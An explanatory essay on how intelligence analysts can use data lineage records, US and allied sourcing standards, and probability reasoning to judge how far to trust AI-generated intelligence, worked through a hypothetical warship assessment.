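# How intelligence analysts use data lineage to decide whether to trust AI-generated intelligence

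## Data lineage, AI-generated intelligence and trust

Data lineage is the record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it to produce a result. In intelligence work, the result is usually a written judgement about something a government cannot observe directly, and someone has to decide how far to trust it. AI systems now translate, sort, summarise and draft part of the material behind such judgements. A paragraph from a language model (an AI system that produces text) reads much the same whether the reporting behind it is good or bad, so an analyst has to look beyond the text to tell which it is.

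In *AI and expertise*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret what they cannot observe themselves. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, for example, so satellites photograph them. An all-source analyst then combines every available kind of reporting, including agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images and the press, into one assessment. Analysts rarely collect this material themselves, so they were judging it second-hand long before AI was introduced.

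The usual reason for using AI in intelligence analysis is the volume of data. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, says it would take millions of analysts to get through everything now available. The foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report from a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, similarly argues that AI can give analysts in British all-source assessment quick access to a far greater range of data.

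### Where AI enters the work

Intelligence agencies use AI at several stages between collecting data and finishing a report. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles US satellite imagery and mapping, runs a system called NGA Maven. It finds and classifies objects in images and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested about 300 AI projects in a year, including language translation. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

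In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also describes his plans for AI tools that would sort incoming material by importance, flag trends, help draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a person contributed to that first report. Defense One reports only that the CIA used AI to generate it, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human was involved.

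AI-generated intelligence is an intelligence product, or a judgement within one, that an AI system created with little or no human drafting. AI-enriched intelligence is a wider category that covers anything derived wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI, such as a human-written paper based on a machine-translated phone call.

Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and includes a matrix showing whether a machine was used to interpret the image or to disseminate the product. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who was NGA's director when he described the label, wanted commanders to be able to ask further questions. NGA has not released the template, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also names the software or the version.

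*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published by the CIA, describes how, as AI tools spread, officers spend less time collecting and processing information by hand and more time overseeing AI systems and verifying their output. To verify that output, officers need something to check it against.

### A warship about to leave port

In a hypothetical case, an AI system drafts a short assessment that a warship will probably leave port within days. In support, it mentions satellite imagery of the ship refuelling, an intercepted message announcing that the ship will sail, and two press reports that the navy has cancelled the crew's leave. An all-source analyst who receives the assessment counts four pieces of evidence, all supporting its conclusion.

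The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a vocabulary for describing where information came from. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as a record of the people and things involved in producing, influencing or delivering an item. An entity is the thing whose history is recorded, such as an image or a sentence. An activity, such as translating, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and running software can be an agent. A derivation links an entity to the earlier one it came from. An intercepted message and its English translation are therefore two entities linked by a derivation, and that step can introduce errors.

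Laid out this way, the warship assessment has the following lineage.

| Step | What happens | What a reader of the finished text cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image | A satellite photographs the harbour. | The date of the picture and the cloud over part of the quay |
| 2. Label | A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, attaches the label "warship refuelling". | The program's version, its confidence score, and that no person looked at the picture |
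| 3. Intercept | A receiver records a short radio message in a foreign language. | The original words and the identity of the speaker |
| 4. Translation | A translation program renders the message as "we sail on Friday". | That the verb can also mean "we are ready to sail" |
| 5. Press | A dockworker posts on social media that the navy has cancelled the crew's leave. Two news sites each write up the post. | That both reports come from one post |
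| 6. Triage | A filter searches for items about the ship, passes on these four and drops the rest. | What it dropped, including a notice of repairs to the ship's engine |
| 7. Draft | A language model summarises the four items and writes the assessment. | The model's version and instructions, and a "possibly" in one news report that the summary left out |

The rows, in order, are the lineage. *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022) is a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It defines lineage as a description of the data's path from its source to where it is now, including the changes made along the way, and adds that lineage should amount to a "reproducible ancestry". The transformation record is the part that lists processing, here steps 2, 4, 6 and 7 with the tool and version for each.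 Provenance is broader than both and would also cover who the dockworker is and who operates the satellite.

Chain of custody comes from the handling of evidence. NIST's *chain of custody*, a definition from the US standards agency, describes a record of each person who handled an item, when they collected or transferred it, and why. CISA's *Chain of Custody* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency, applies the same idea to data and systems. A chain of custody guards against tampering and loss, but a recording can still be mistranslated even if every officer who held it signed for it.

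People do not use these words consistently. ODNI defines "provenance" more narrowly than the web standard does, as the data's origin, custody and location. It puts processing steps under "lineage" and "pedigree", and "pedigree" also includes an assessment of the data's quality. An analyst who asked a US data officer for the provenance of the warship assessment might get steps 1, 3 and 5 and nothing about the classifier. Research World's *In the Age of AI, Every Insight Needs a Chain of Custody*, a consultant's essay for a business audience, sensibly recommends writing "unknown" where nobody captured a detail, because readers can mistake a record with a blank for a complete one.

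Even a full record has limits, and the warship case shows a few of them. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US signals intelligence agency and its American and allied partners, advises organisations to trace the origins of data and log its path through an AI system. Step 5 happened outside the analysts' agency, though, so a log that begins when that agency downloads the two articles will show two publishers and two texts but not the dockworker. The result is circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm each other but come from one source.

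A system may also use data that does not affect its answer. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, Moreau and Missier would not ordinarily call the painting a derivation from that paint. Similarly, a log showing that the language model received all four items does not establish that all four affected the judgement. The model might have written the same sentence from the image alone.

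A record of where information came from doesn't show whether it is true, so the dockworker's post could have a flawless record and still be a rumour. NSA makes the same point about Content Credentials, a kind of secured metadata that travels with a media file and shows where it came from and who edited it.

The finished text leaves out some of the analyst's reasoning as well as data. In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes complain that finished documents rarely include the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered or the source biases the analyst weighed. In the warship example, the obvious alternative is that the crew is fuelling the ship to test a repaired engine. The practitioners want each item to include a record of its source, the system action that brought it up and the analyst's decisions about it. They are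 describing their own product, and they concede that they have not yet shown results over a long period.

### What analysts could have done themselves

An analyst with time and the right colleagues could redo several steps in the table. For example, a linguist can listen to the intercept again, and an imagery specialist can look at the picture. In two essays from June 2026, George Ellison of the University of Lancashire distinguishes AI outputs by whether analysts could have produced them themselves. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) calls an output AI-facilitated when automation does something analysts could do themselves, only faster, at larger scale or with more fidelity. It calls an output AI-generated when a semi-autonomous technique finds patterns that analysts could not have found working alone.

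In practice, facilitated and generated outputs differ in how analysts can check them. For facilitated outputs, Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) suggests that it may be enough for analysts to do a subset by hand and compare the results. For generated outputs, there is often no handmade version to compare with. Suppose the agency also had a model trained on ten years of harbour records, and the model gave departure a high probability because of a combination of fuel deliveries, radio traffic and tides that nobody had noticed. The agency's linguists and imagery specialists could not check that result by redoing the analysis themselves.

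What the analyst can do is ask whether the estimate's preconditions hold. Ellison names three. The data must contain the pattern and enough cases to find it. The analysts must know the subject well enough to interpret the pattern, and it must turn up again in comparable data gathered in a similar way. Even then, he warns, such estimates:

- are more accurate for the average of a sample than for any single case, and the analyst cares about one ship;
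- carry over to the wider population only if the sample represented it, so records from one navy may mislead about another;
- do not reveal causes;
- are rarely accurate about the future, and then only if outside changes do not disturb whatever produced the data, which the outbreak of a war might well do;
- gain no proof from coming true, since the ship may sail on Friday by chance.

The distinction is useful but imprecise, because Ellison bases it both on whether analysts could have done the work themselves and on whether the system uses simple rule-following automation or machine learning. These criteria conflict for the warship classifier, which would normally be a product of machine learning but does a job that a trained person can do by looking. The analyst's own ability seems the better guide for deciding how to check an output.

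His label also differs from AI-generated intelligence, which depends on who did the drafting. The warship assessment is AI-generated intelligence because a language model wrote it, but most of its inputs are AI-facilitated. Both essays are arguments based on earlier reports and statistical reasoning. Ellison did not test whether analysts check an output when they are able to.

### Trust and reliance

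Trust is a person's attitude that a system will serve their purpose when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with an output, such as accepting, checking, discounting or rejecting it. The two often go together, but they don't have to. An analyst who doesn't trust the classifier may still forward the warship assessment because a commander wants an answer in twenty minutes. Another may trust it and still phone the imagery desk out of habit.

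Researchers therefore have to measure trust separately from behaviour. Dstl treats trust as a subjective measure, like how demanding or frustrating people find a task, and separates it from both performance (whether the answer is right and how fast the analysts work) and behaviour. Figures for the general public and workforce suggest how far trust and behaviour can differ. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey cited by Research World, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 66% of employees relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. These figures are not evidence about intelligence analysts, who have different training and rules.

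The aim is calibrated trust, which is high where a system is usually right and low where it is usually wrong, rather than more trust overall. If a classifier recognises ships well in clear daylight but badly through cloud, a calibrated analyst believes it on clear days and calls for a second look on cloudy ones. An analyst who always trusts it moderately trusts it too little on clear days and too much on cloudy ones. A lineage record is useful if it helps the analyst distinguish these cases. It could also do harm if its length and official appearance made a poor assessment more persuasive.

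Three questions come out of this.

To understand the sources and the processing, Ellison would have analysts ask what kinds of question the tool can address, whether its training data resemble the data at hand, and what its outputs represent. Those questions are mostly about the tool. An analyst could know the classifier thoroughly and still miss the shared post and the discarded repair notice, because those are facts about one particular assessment.

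An analyst who learns from the lineage record that both press reports trace back to the dockworker's post should stop counting them as two independent sources. Researchers would need to observe analysts or run experiments to learn whether they even open the record, and whether they make this correction under time pressure.

Trust in a result depends on both data quality and technique, because improving one may not fix problems in the other. Data quality means how accurate, complete, current, representative and traceable the data are for the question asked. Technique means the method that turns the data into a result, which may be an AI model or a structured procedure that people follow. A better translation program would correct the verb in the intercept, but the two press reports would still rely on a single post. A newer satellite image would help very little if the classifier mistakes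 tugs for fuel barges.

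## What written standards require analysts to record

US intelligence agencies had written rules about sources long before they had language models. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recounts that in 2004, after a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law that led to common standards for analysis. ODNI issued directives on analysis and on sourcing in 2007 and replaced both in 2015. These documents show what analysts are supposed to do, but an analyst who has twenty minutes to answer a commander may do much less.

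### Analysis and sourcing

The main US rulebook is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known by its number, ICD 203 (ICD stands for Intelligence Community Directive). It contains nine tradecraft standards. An analytic product should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methodologies
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. separate underlying information from assumptions and judgements
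4. analyse alternatives
5. address what matters to the customer
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether its judgements have changed since earlier products
8. make accurate judgements
9. use visual information where it helps.

ICD 203 covers lineage mainly in its standard on sources, data and methodologies. Analysts should describe the factors that affect a source's quality, including its age, completeness, access, motives and biases, technical aspects of collection, and the chance that an adversary planted it. The directive does not define "methodologies". McMahon, a senior US government analyst, thinks the word is broad enough to cover a note on what an AI tool contributed. But he adds that an analyst may not know that someone used AI on the material at an earlier stage.

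The rules on uncertainty fit AI output less well. In the earlier example, the warship will "probably" leave port, which ICD 203 defines as a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts separately state their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A classifier's confidence score of 0.9 for "warship refuelling" applies only to the label on one picture, and ICD 203 has no rule for converting it into either a likelihood or a confidence level for the judgement that the ship will leave port.

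Analysts also find it harder to separate information from judgement when a program has handled the information first. ODNI defines a judgement as a conclusion based on underlying information, analysis and assumptions. The label "warship refuelling" fits that definition fairly well, because a program inferred it from pixels. But the standard concerns *analysts'* judgements, and an analyst who writes "imagery shows the ship refuelling" will probably think of the label as information.

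ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, requires analysts to write an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, date, page number and usually its title, with an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it. It also gives the classification of the document and of the part the analyst used. A source descriptor, in the text or the endnote, covers the source's quality and credibility.

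The analyst should cite the most original source that has the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". For an analyst who doesn't read the language of an intercept, that may be the English translation. The endnote would then cite text that a program has already changed by translating it.

ICD 206 also strongly encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement. In it, the analyst describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which sources matter most, and which actually corroborate or contradict each other. This is the natural place to tell readers that two press reports come from one dockworker's post.

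Neither directive mentions AI. ODNI amended ICD 203 in December 2022 to give more independence to its ombuds, an official who hears complaints about biased analysis. A later amendment requires annual training. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* showed no replacement for either directive. The list leaves out ICD 203's amendments, though, so there could be smaller changes it doesn't show.

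### Rules written for AI

ODNI first set citation rules for AI in ICS 206-01, a standard on open sources that it signed on 2 December 2024. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told the outlet that the new standard applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting.

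Much of the standard deals with companies that collect and resell other people's data. According to Pangea Research's article on the standard, when a provider is not the original source, the analyst should record who created or owns the data, where it is hosted, and any enrichments or changes, which amounts to a small transformation record. Analysts must also keep a copy of a source for at least a year if it changes rapidly and helped to shape their conclusions, since a post like the dockworker's might soon be deleted.

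For AI tools, Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's blog post about the standard, lists the details an analyst must document:

- the name of the tool or system
- the model's version and relevant parameters
- where the training data came from
- measures of performance, such as precision (the share of flagged items that the program got right) and recall (the share of the real cases that it found).

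Pangea Research explains the reasoning by comparing an AI tool to a human source, where training data corresponds to the source's access and the tool's accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison works quite well for the warship classifier, whose only information about ships comes from the pictures its developers used. It works less well for the language model that wrote the draft, because the model's training data probably contain nothing about this week's harbour and its access to the event consists of the four items the filter passed on.

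ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025, since amended) is the directive on AI for all US intelligence agencies. Agencies must track each AI system's provenance throughout its life, list their models in a central registry and make their AI auditable. They must also keep data traceable between a system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must design AI so that staff can still follow ICD 203 and ICD 206.

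Recipients should be told, for example by a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This partly solves the problem McMahon raises, that an analyst may not know AI was involved. But agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Free public AI tools are also exempt from most of the directive if an agency uses them unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

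An analyst could find the classifier's version and developer in a model registry, but not which picture the classifier labelled or with what score. Only the traceability requirement covers individual results, and ODNI leaves each agency to decide what is practicable.

### British and NATO practice

The UK's Common Analytical Standards, which guide intelligence assessment across the British government, require work to be auditable. This may take more than endnotes. A reviewer retracing the warship judgement would want the items the filter dropped as well as the four it kept, and the instructions given to the language model. CETaS has separately proposed a formal accreditation programme that would examine AI systems before analysts use them in British assessment.

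NATO members grade incoming reports with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the particular item. F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. Analysts rate the two separately because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular item is true. But in a 1975 study for the US Army, Michael Samet found that officers interpreted the same grades quite differently and did not treat the two ratings as independent.

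Circular reporting can also mislead someone who applies the scale carefully. A 1 means that other independent sources confirm the item, so an analyst who hadn't found the dockworker's post could give the story about cancelled leave a 1 because two news sites reported it. The scale has no grade for processing, so although the intercept might come from an excellent receiver and concern a plausible event, neither grade would convey any doubt about the translation.

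### The warship assessment under the US rules

Suppose a US agency issues the warship assessment as a finished product, and that its own collectors supplied the image and the intercept.

| Fact in the lineage | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Date of the picture | The endnote must give the source's date. A descriptor should note any large gap between the picture and its publication. |
| Cloud over the quay | The analyst should describe it if it affects a judgement. |
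| Classifier's version and score | ICD 206 has no endnote field for either. "Methodologies" in ICD 203 might cover them. |
| That no person looked at the picture | ICD 505 requires notice that AI produced the label, unless secrecy prevents it. The notice need not mention human checking. |
| Original words of the intercept | The endnote must let a cleared reader find the cited report, which may contain only the translation. |
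| Identity of the speaker | A descriptor should cover the speaker's access and possible bias, as far as the intercept report gives them. |
| The verb's other meaning | No field exists for it. The analyst must explain major uncertainties but has to know about this one first. |
| The dockworker's post | The analyst should cite the most original usable source, which is the post. |
| The discarded repair notice | Nothing requires the analyst to record what a filter dropped. |
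| Language model's version and instructions | ICS 206-01 requires the version and relevant settings for AI tools that analysts cite. How far this reaches into classified reporting is unclear. |
| The lost "possibly" | The analyst must convey uncertainty, but a reader would notice the loss only by opening the cited article. |

The rules are strongest on where an item came from and weakest on what programs did to it afterwards. This is understandable, because ODNI wrote ICD 206 for analysts who read and cited reports. A translator or imagery specialist might have worked on a report earlier, but that person's own agency vouched for the work.

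The repair notice is the worst omission. ICD 203 requires analysts to draw on all relevant information and to acknowledge significant evidence against their judgement, but an analyst who never saw the notice would not knowingly break either rule. The obvious remedy is to list what the software rejected, but ICD 206 discourages this. It allows optional references for background reading, but forbids analysts to include them only to show how widely they searched. That rule sensibly prevents padding when a human does the searching, but when software does it, the next analyst may need to see what was rejected.

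The rules on press reports look better, since they would lead a careful analyst to the dockworker. But if neither news site links to the post, an analyst could in good faith write a complete endnote for each article, with a date, a title and an identifier, and the reader would still count two sources when both articles came from the same post.

### Scoring the AI system

Some of the missing facts are about the software more than the assessment. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) applies ICD 203's nine standards to AI systems. The scorecard, MAST, rates a system from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each standard. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen adapted the criteria from a form that the Department of Homeland Security uses to grade human analysis.

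Their example is a system that sorts an analyst's incoming documents by topic, gives each topic a title and summarises the material. For such a system, the nine standards become questions like these:

- **Sources, data and methods.** Does it describe how accurate, complete and recent its sources are, their pedigree, and whether deception is possible?
- **Uncertainty.** Does it indicate how uncertain both the data and the result are?
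- **Distinguishing.** Can the analyst tell the summary apart from the reports and sentences behind it?
- **Alternatives.** Does it offer other topics or summaries when the data are noisy or thin?
- **Relevance.** Does it tell the analyst something useful about the task?
- **Argument.** Does the reasoning hold together, and does it combine evidence, context and assumptions?
- **Consistency.** Does it explain why a result differs from an earlier one?
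- **Accuracy.** Does it give clear probabilities, such as "likely", in place of vague possibilities?
- **Visuals.** Do its charts or maps clarify the result?

A system would earn a "good" for distinguishing information from assumptions and judgments if it stated how many reports went into a summary and linked to them. It would also come with a datasheet on the assumptions behind the choice of data, a model card on the type of model, and a factsheet on its purpose. The system would do poorly on analysis of alternatives if it offered only one summary of a confused set of documents.

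In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) ask for more detail about the data. They want an AI product to disclose why its developers chose the data, how they collected and labelled them, and what they used to train the model. They also ask for the system's intended use, its lineage and the data that most influenced a prediction. For the warship classifier, an analyst might learn from these disclosures that the people who labelled the training pictures didn't distinguish fuel barges from tugs. Blasch, Sung and colleagues also caution against using machine summaries of several documents without checking the source information, and ask whether a translated quotation still represents what the speaker meant.

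These are good questions to put to a developer, but like Ellison's, they are mostly about the tool. A system could score highly for sourcing and still summarise two articles that came from one post. The accuracy criterion in the 2021 paper is also a little misleading, because it rewards clear probabilities even if they are wrong. Blasch and colleagues present their three case studies as notional, so they show how someone might fill in a scorecard but not whether doing so helps an analyst. Other researchers have since tested this in experiments.

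### Proposals for reform

McMahon proposes amending ICD 203. He works through two of its standards, the separation of information from judgement and the analysis of alternatives, to see what a generative AI tool would have to do. In his hypothetical example, a surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that says the suspect drove "evasively" adds an interpretation. McMahon wants the tool to report the manoeuvres first, then offer the interpretation separately and cite a source on what counter-surveillance driving looks like. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its finding.

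He would require the tool to link to its source documents and put borrowed wording in quotation marks, so that an analyst can recreate the finding. It should also explain why any alternative explanation is weaker. In the warship case, a tool that met these conditions would have kept the "possibly" or at least led the analyst back to it.

McMahon's draft amendment is narrower. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately leaves out data that other AI tools may have processed beforehand, because a requirement to attest to every use of AI in search and retrieval would be very hard to meet. That is realistic, but it means the amendment would not cover classifiers, translation programs or filters. He also proposes a standing working group on AI and the standards, and a pre-mortem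 in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and another works out how that use could fail.

ODNI has not put his wording into ICD 203. ICD 505, issued about seven months after his paper, contains a similar principle that staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to review, challenge and reject what it recommends. The CIA's first AI-generated report seems to conflict with this principle, if Semafor is right that no human was involved. Someone would still be responsible for that report under ICD 505, but it is hard to see how that person could explain reasoning they took no part in.

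Other reformers think the finished report is out of date. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, former CIA senior analyst Schlickenmaier argues for changing the whole craft of intelligence around software and warns that US agencies may otherwise become obsolete. Schlickenmaier calls for new investments and policies to support the change. The practitioners who wrote for The Cipher Brief in July 2026 want more than faster production and would replace the finished report with a searchable log of the analysis.

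The log proposed in The Cipher Brief would preserve each judgement unrevised, so that someone could score it once the outcome is known. The proposal suggests Brier scoring, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an analyst gives the ship a 0.7 chance of sailing, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it sails and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays in port. Lower scores are better. One score means little, but over hundreds of forecasts an agency could learn whether events an analyst gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The log could also help trace a bad forecast to a particular error, such as giving too much weight to one source. The proposal notes that keeping a log does not in itself make anyone more accurate.

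One proposal is to delegate sorting and flagging to AI and leave judgement to people, on the grounds that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a dependable record of how it reached a conclusion. The CIA's planned AI tools would go further by helping to draft key judgements.

The objections to a full log are cost, secrecy and overload, and existing rules already allow for all three. In a crisis, an agency can issue a product before its sourcing is complete if it reissues it with full sourcing within 30 days. Agencies can also apply for exemptions for types of product that could never comply. Justifying every decision about every incoming item would take analysts much more time, unless software captured most of the record automatically. The contributors expect AI to do this, but they give no figures for the cost.

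Secrecy is a harder problem to solve with automation. ODNI lets analysts omit details from an endnote if those details would raise the classification of the whole product, and it requires agencies to remove sourcing information before they publish anything. Under ICD 505, if a model could reveal classified data it has processed, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of those data. A log containing the original words of an intercept could reveal which radio link the agency was listening to, so the commander who most needs to question the warship assessment might be unable to open its log.

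ICD 206 tells analysts to give enough sourcing for readers to assess the product but to avoid exhaustive lists. A workable compromise would be to store the full lineage record and show readers a short source summary, with links for those who have clearance. ODNI had already called in 2015 for a way to give authorised readers access to cited material without adding text. A proposal in The Cipher Brief would instead let customers question the lineage record through an AI chat system. Customers would have less to read, but the answers would be AI summaries, which someone would also have to check against the record.

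## What theory says a lineage record can and cannot show

The written standards leave several facts about the warship assessment unrecorded. Probability theory can help estimate roughly how much each gap matters, which the standards don't do. The warship percentages below are only meant to illustrate how probabilities combine, since nobody has measured how often dockworkers are right about sailing dates.

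### One source counted twice

Suppose that before reading the press, an analyst gives the ship a 20 per cent chance of sailing within days, or odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence, the analyst multiplies those odds by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the ship were about to sail than if it were staying. If a news report of cancelled leave is four times likelier when a ship is about to sail, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. A second, independent report multiplies them by 4 again, to 16 to 4, or 80 per cent.

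But both articles in the warship case are rewrites of the same post. Once the first article exists, the second is equally likely to appear whether the ship is sailing or staying, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability remains 50 per cent. An analyst who doesn't know about the post will reach 80 per cent, the top of the range that ICD 203 calls "probably", when the evidence supports an even chance.

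Many real cases fall in between. If the second reporter also rang a sailor's family, the second article might deserve a factor of 2, which would give 67 per cent. An analyst who sees the call in the lineage record knows that the article adds something, but must still judge how much.

Analysts knew about this problem long before AI. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, he warns that reports may agree only because they are redundant, in which case many may be no more informative than one.

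Engineers who work on sensor networks call this kind of double-counting "data incest". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes how participants count someone's information more than once because they don't know who has been talking to whom, and so become overconfident. Correcting the error means subtracting the repeated information, which requires a fairly detailed record.

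Suppose two colleagues each send the analyst an overall view of the warship. One combines the post (a factor of 4) with the image (a factor of 2) and reports a factor of 8. The other combines the same post with the intercept (a factor of 1.5) and reports a factor of 6. If the analyst multiplies 8 by 6, the resulting factor of 48 raises the original probability from 20 per cent to 92 per cent, but it counts the post twice. With the full lineage, the analyst can see the repetition and divide by 4, which leaves a factor of 12 and a probability of 75 per cent.

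If the analyst knows only that the colleagues shared something, the analyst cannot tell what to divide by. If the shared item had been worth a factor of 2, the right answer would have been 86 per cent. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) works through a similar case in a small network. The last participant removes the double-counting completely by subtracting an early estimate that had arrived by several routes. Without the direct link to that estimate, the participant cannot remove the double-counting exactly. A lineage record with one gap may therefore be enough to warn an analyst about double-counting but not to correct it.

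### Errors along the chain

The warship material passed through five steps that could have introduced mistakes: labelling the image, translating the intercept, writing up the post, filtering the items and drafting the assessment. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

So there is nearly a one-in-four chance of at least one error, although every step looks reliable. People tend to miss this. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of the same book, Heuer explains that people often average the probabilities in a sequence of events when they should multiply them. If three events are each 70 per cent likely, the chance of all three is 34 per cent, but it seems to be about 70 per cent. Adding a fourth such event lowers the chance to 24 per cent, even though the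 extra detail may make the story more convincing.

The figure of 77 per cent assumes that errors in the five steps are independent. They may not be if one language model did both the translating and the drafting, because a gap in its knowledge of naval vocabulary could cause errors in both. When errors cluster in this way, more assessments are free of error. The chance of an error-free assessment would be 95 per cent if all five steps always failed together, and 75 per cent if no two ever did.

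An error in the chain also doesn't make the conclusion false, because the ship may sail on Friday even if the program mistranslated the intercept. Heuer's calculation leaves out this possibility. In his example, a report is 75 per cent likely to be true and an event is 75 per cent likely if it is, and he multiplies the two to get 56 per cent. That is right only if the event cannot happen when the report is false. If the event would still have a 20 per cent chance in that case, the total is about 61 per cent.

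Listing the steps helps an analyst with twenty minutes decide what to check. Suppose the translation program is right only 70 per cent of the time on short, noisy messages, while the other four steps stay at 95 per cent. The chance that all five steps are right is then 57 per cent. It rises to 81 per cent if a linguist listens to the intercept and confirms or corrects the translation, but only to 60 per cent if an imagery specialist does the same for the label. The analyst needs accuracy figures for each step, as well as the list, to make that choice.

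Even a good accuracy figure is easy to misread. Heuer describes a US pilot in the Vietnam War who identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot identifies aircraft correctly 80 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would call 29 aircraft Cambodian, and 12 of them would be Cambodian, so the chance that the attacking fighter is Cambodian is 41 per cent.

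A ship classifier with the same accuracy would have the same problem in a harbour where only 15 of every 100 ships beside a barge are refuelling. Its "refuelling" label would be wrong more often than right. The lineage record could include the classifier's exact accuracy, but the analyst would still need another source for how common refuelling is.

### The limit that data set on technique

A better technique can reduce errors at each step, but it cannot extract information that the data don't contain. The formal version is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let X be whether the ship sails, Y the reporting and Z an assessment that a program or person computes from Y alone. Then

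I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In words, an assessment cannot hold more information about the ship than the reporting behind it. Xie writes in lecture notes for a Duke University course, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The assessment holds as much information about the ship as the reporting does only when it keeps everything in the reporting that bears on the question.

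This also limits accuracy. Suppose a commander who sees only the finished assessment has a rule for predicting whether ships will sail, and the rule is right 75 per cent of the time. An analyst who has the original reporting could run the program that produced the assessment, get the same result and apply the commander's rule, and would also be right 75 per cent of the time. The analyst's best rule must therefore be at least as good as the commander's. Tran and Kiela (2026) use this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to compare one AI model that sees everything with a team of models that pass messages to each other.

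For the same reason, no later step can restore the repair notice that the filter dropped. If such a notice is three times as likely when the ship is staying in port as when it is leaving, reading it would lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of departure from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. A more powerful language model at the drafting step could not make that adjustment, because it would never receive the notice.

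Readers are unlikely to make up for such a gap by being generally cautious. Heuer cites an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with three of its seven main branches missing. They increased the "all other problems" category by only half as much as was needed to cover the missing branches. The experiment did not test intelligence analysts, but Heuer thinks gaps are probably harder to notice in intelligence work.

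Suppose, for example, that the ship is equally likely to sail or stay, and one report is right 70 per cent of the time in either case. An analyst who believes the report will be right 70 per cent of the time, one who ignores it 50 per cent, and one who believes the opposite 30 per cent. A more elaborate technique can only mix these options, so it cannot be right more than 70 per cent of the time.

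With three independent reports, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the analyst can follow the majority. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time.

| What the analyst has | Information about the ship | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.12 bits | 70% |
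| Three copies of one report | 0.12 bits | 70% |
| Three independent reports | 0.31 bits | 78.4% |

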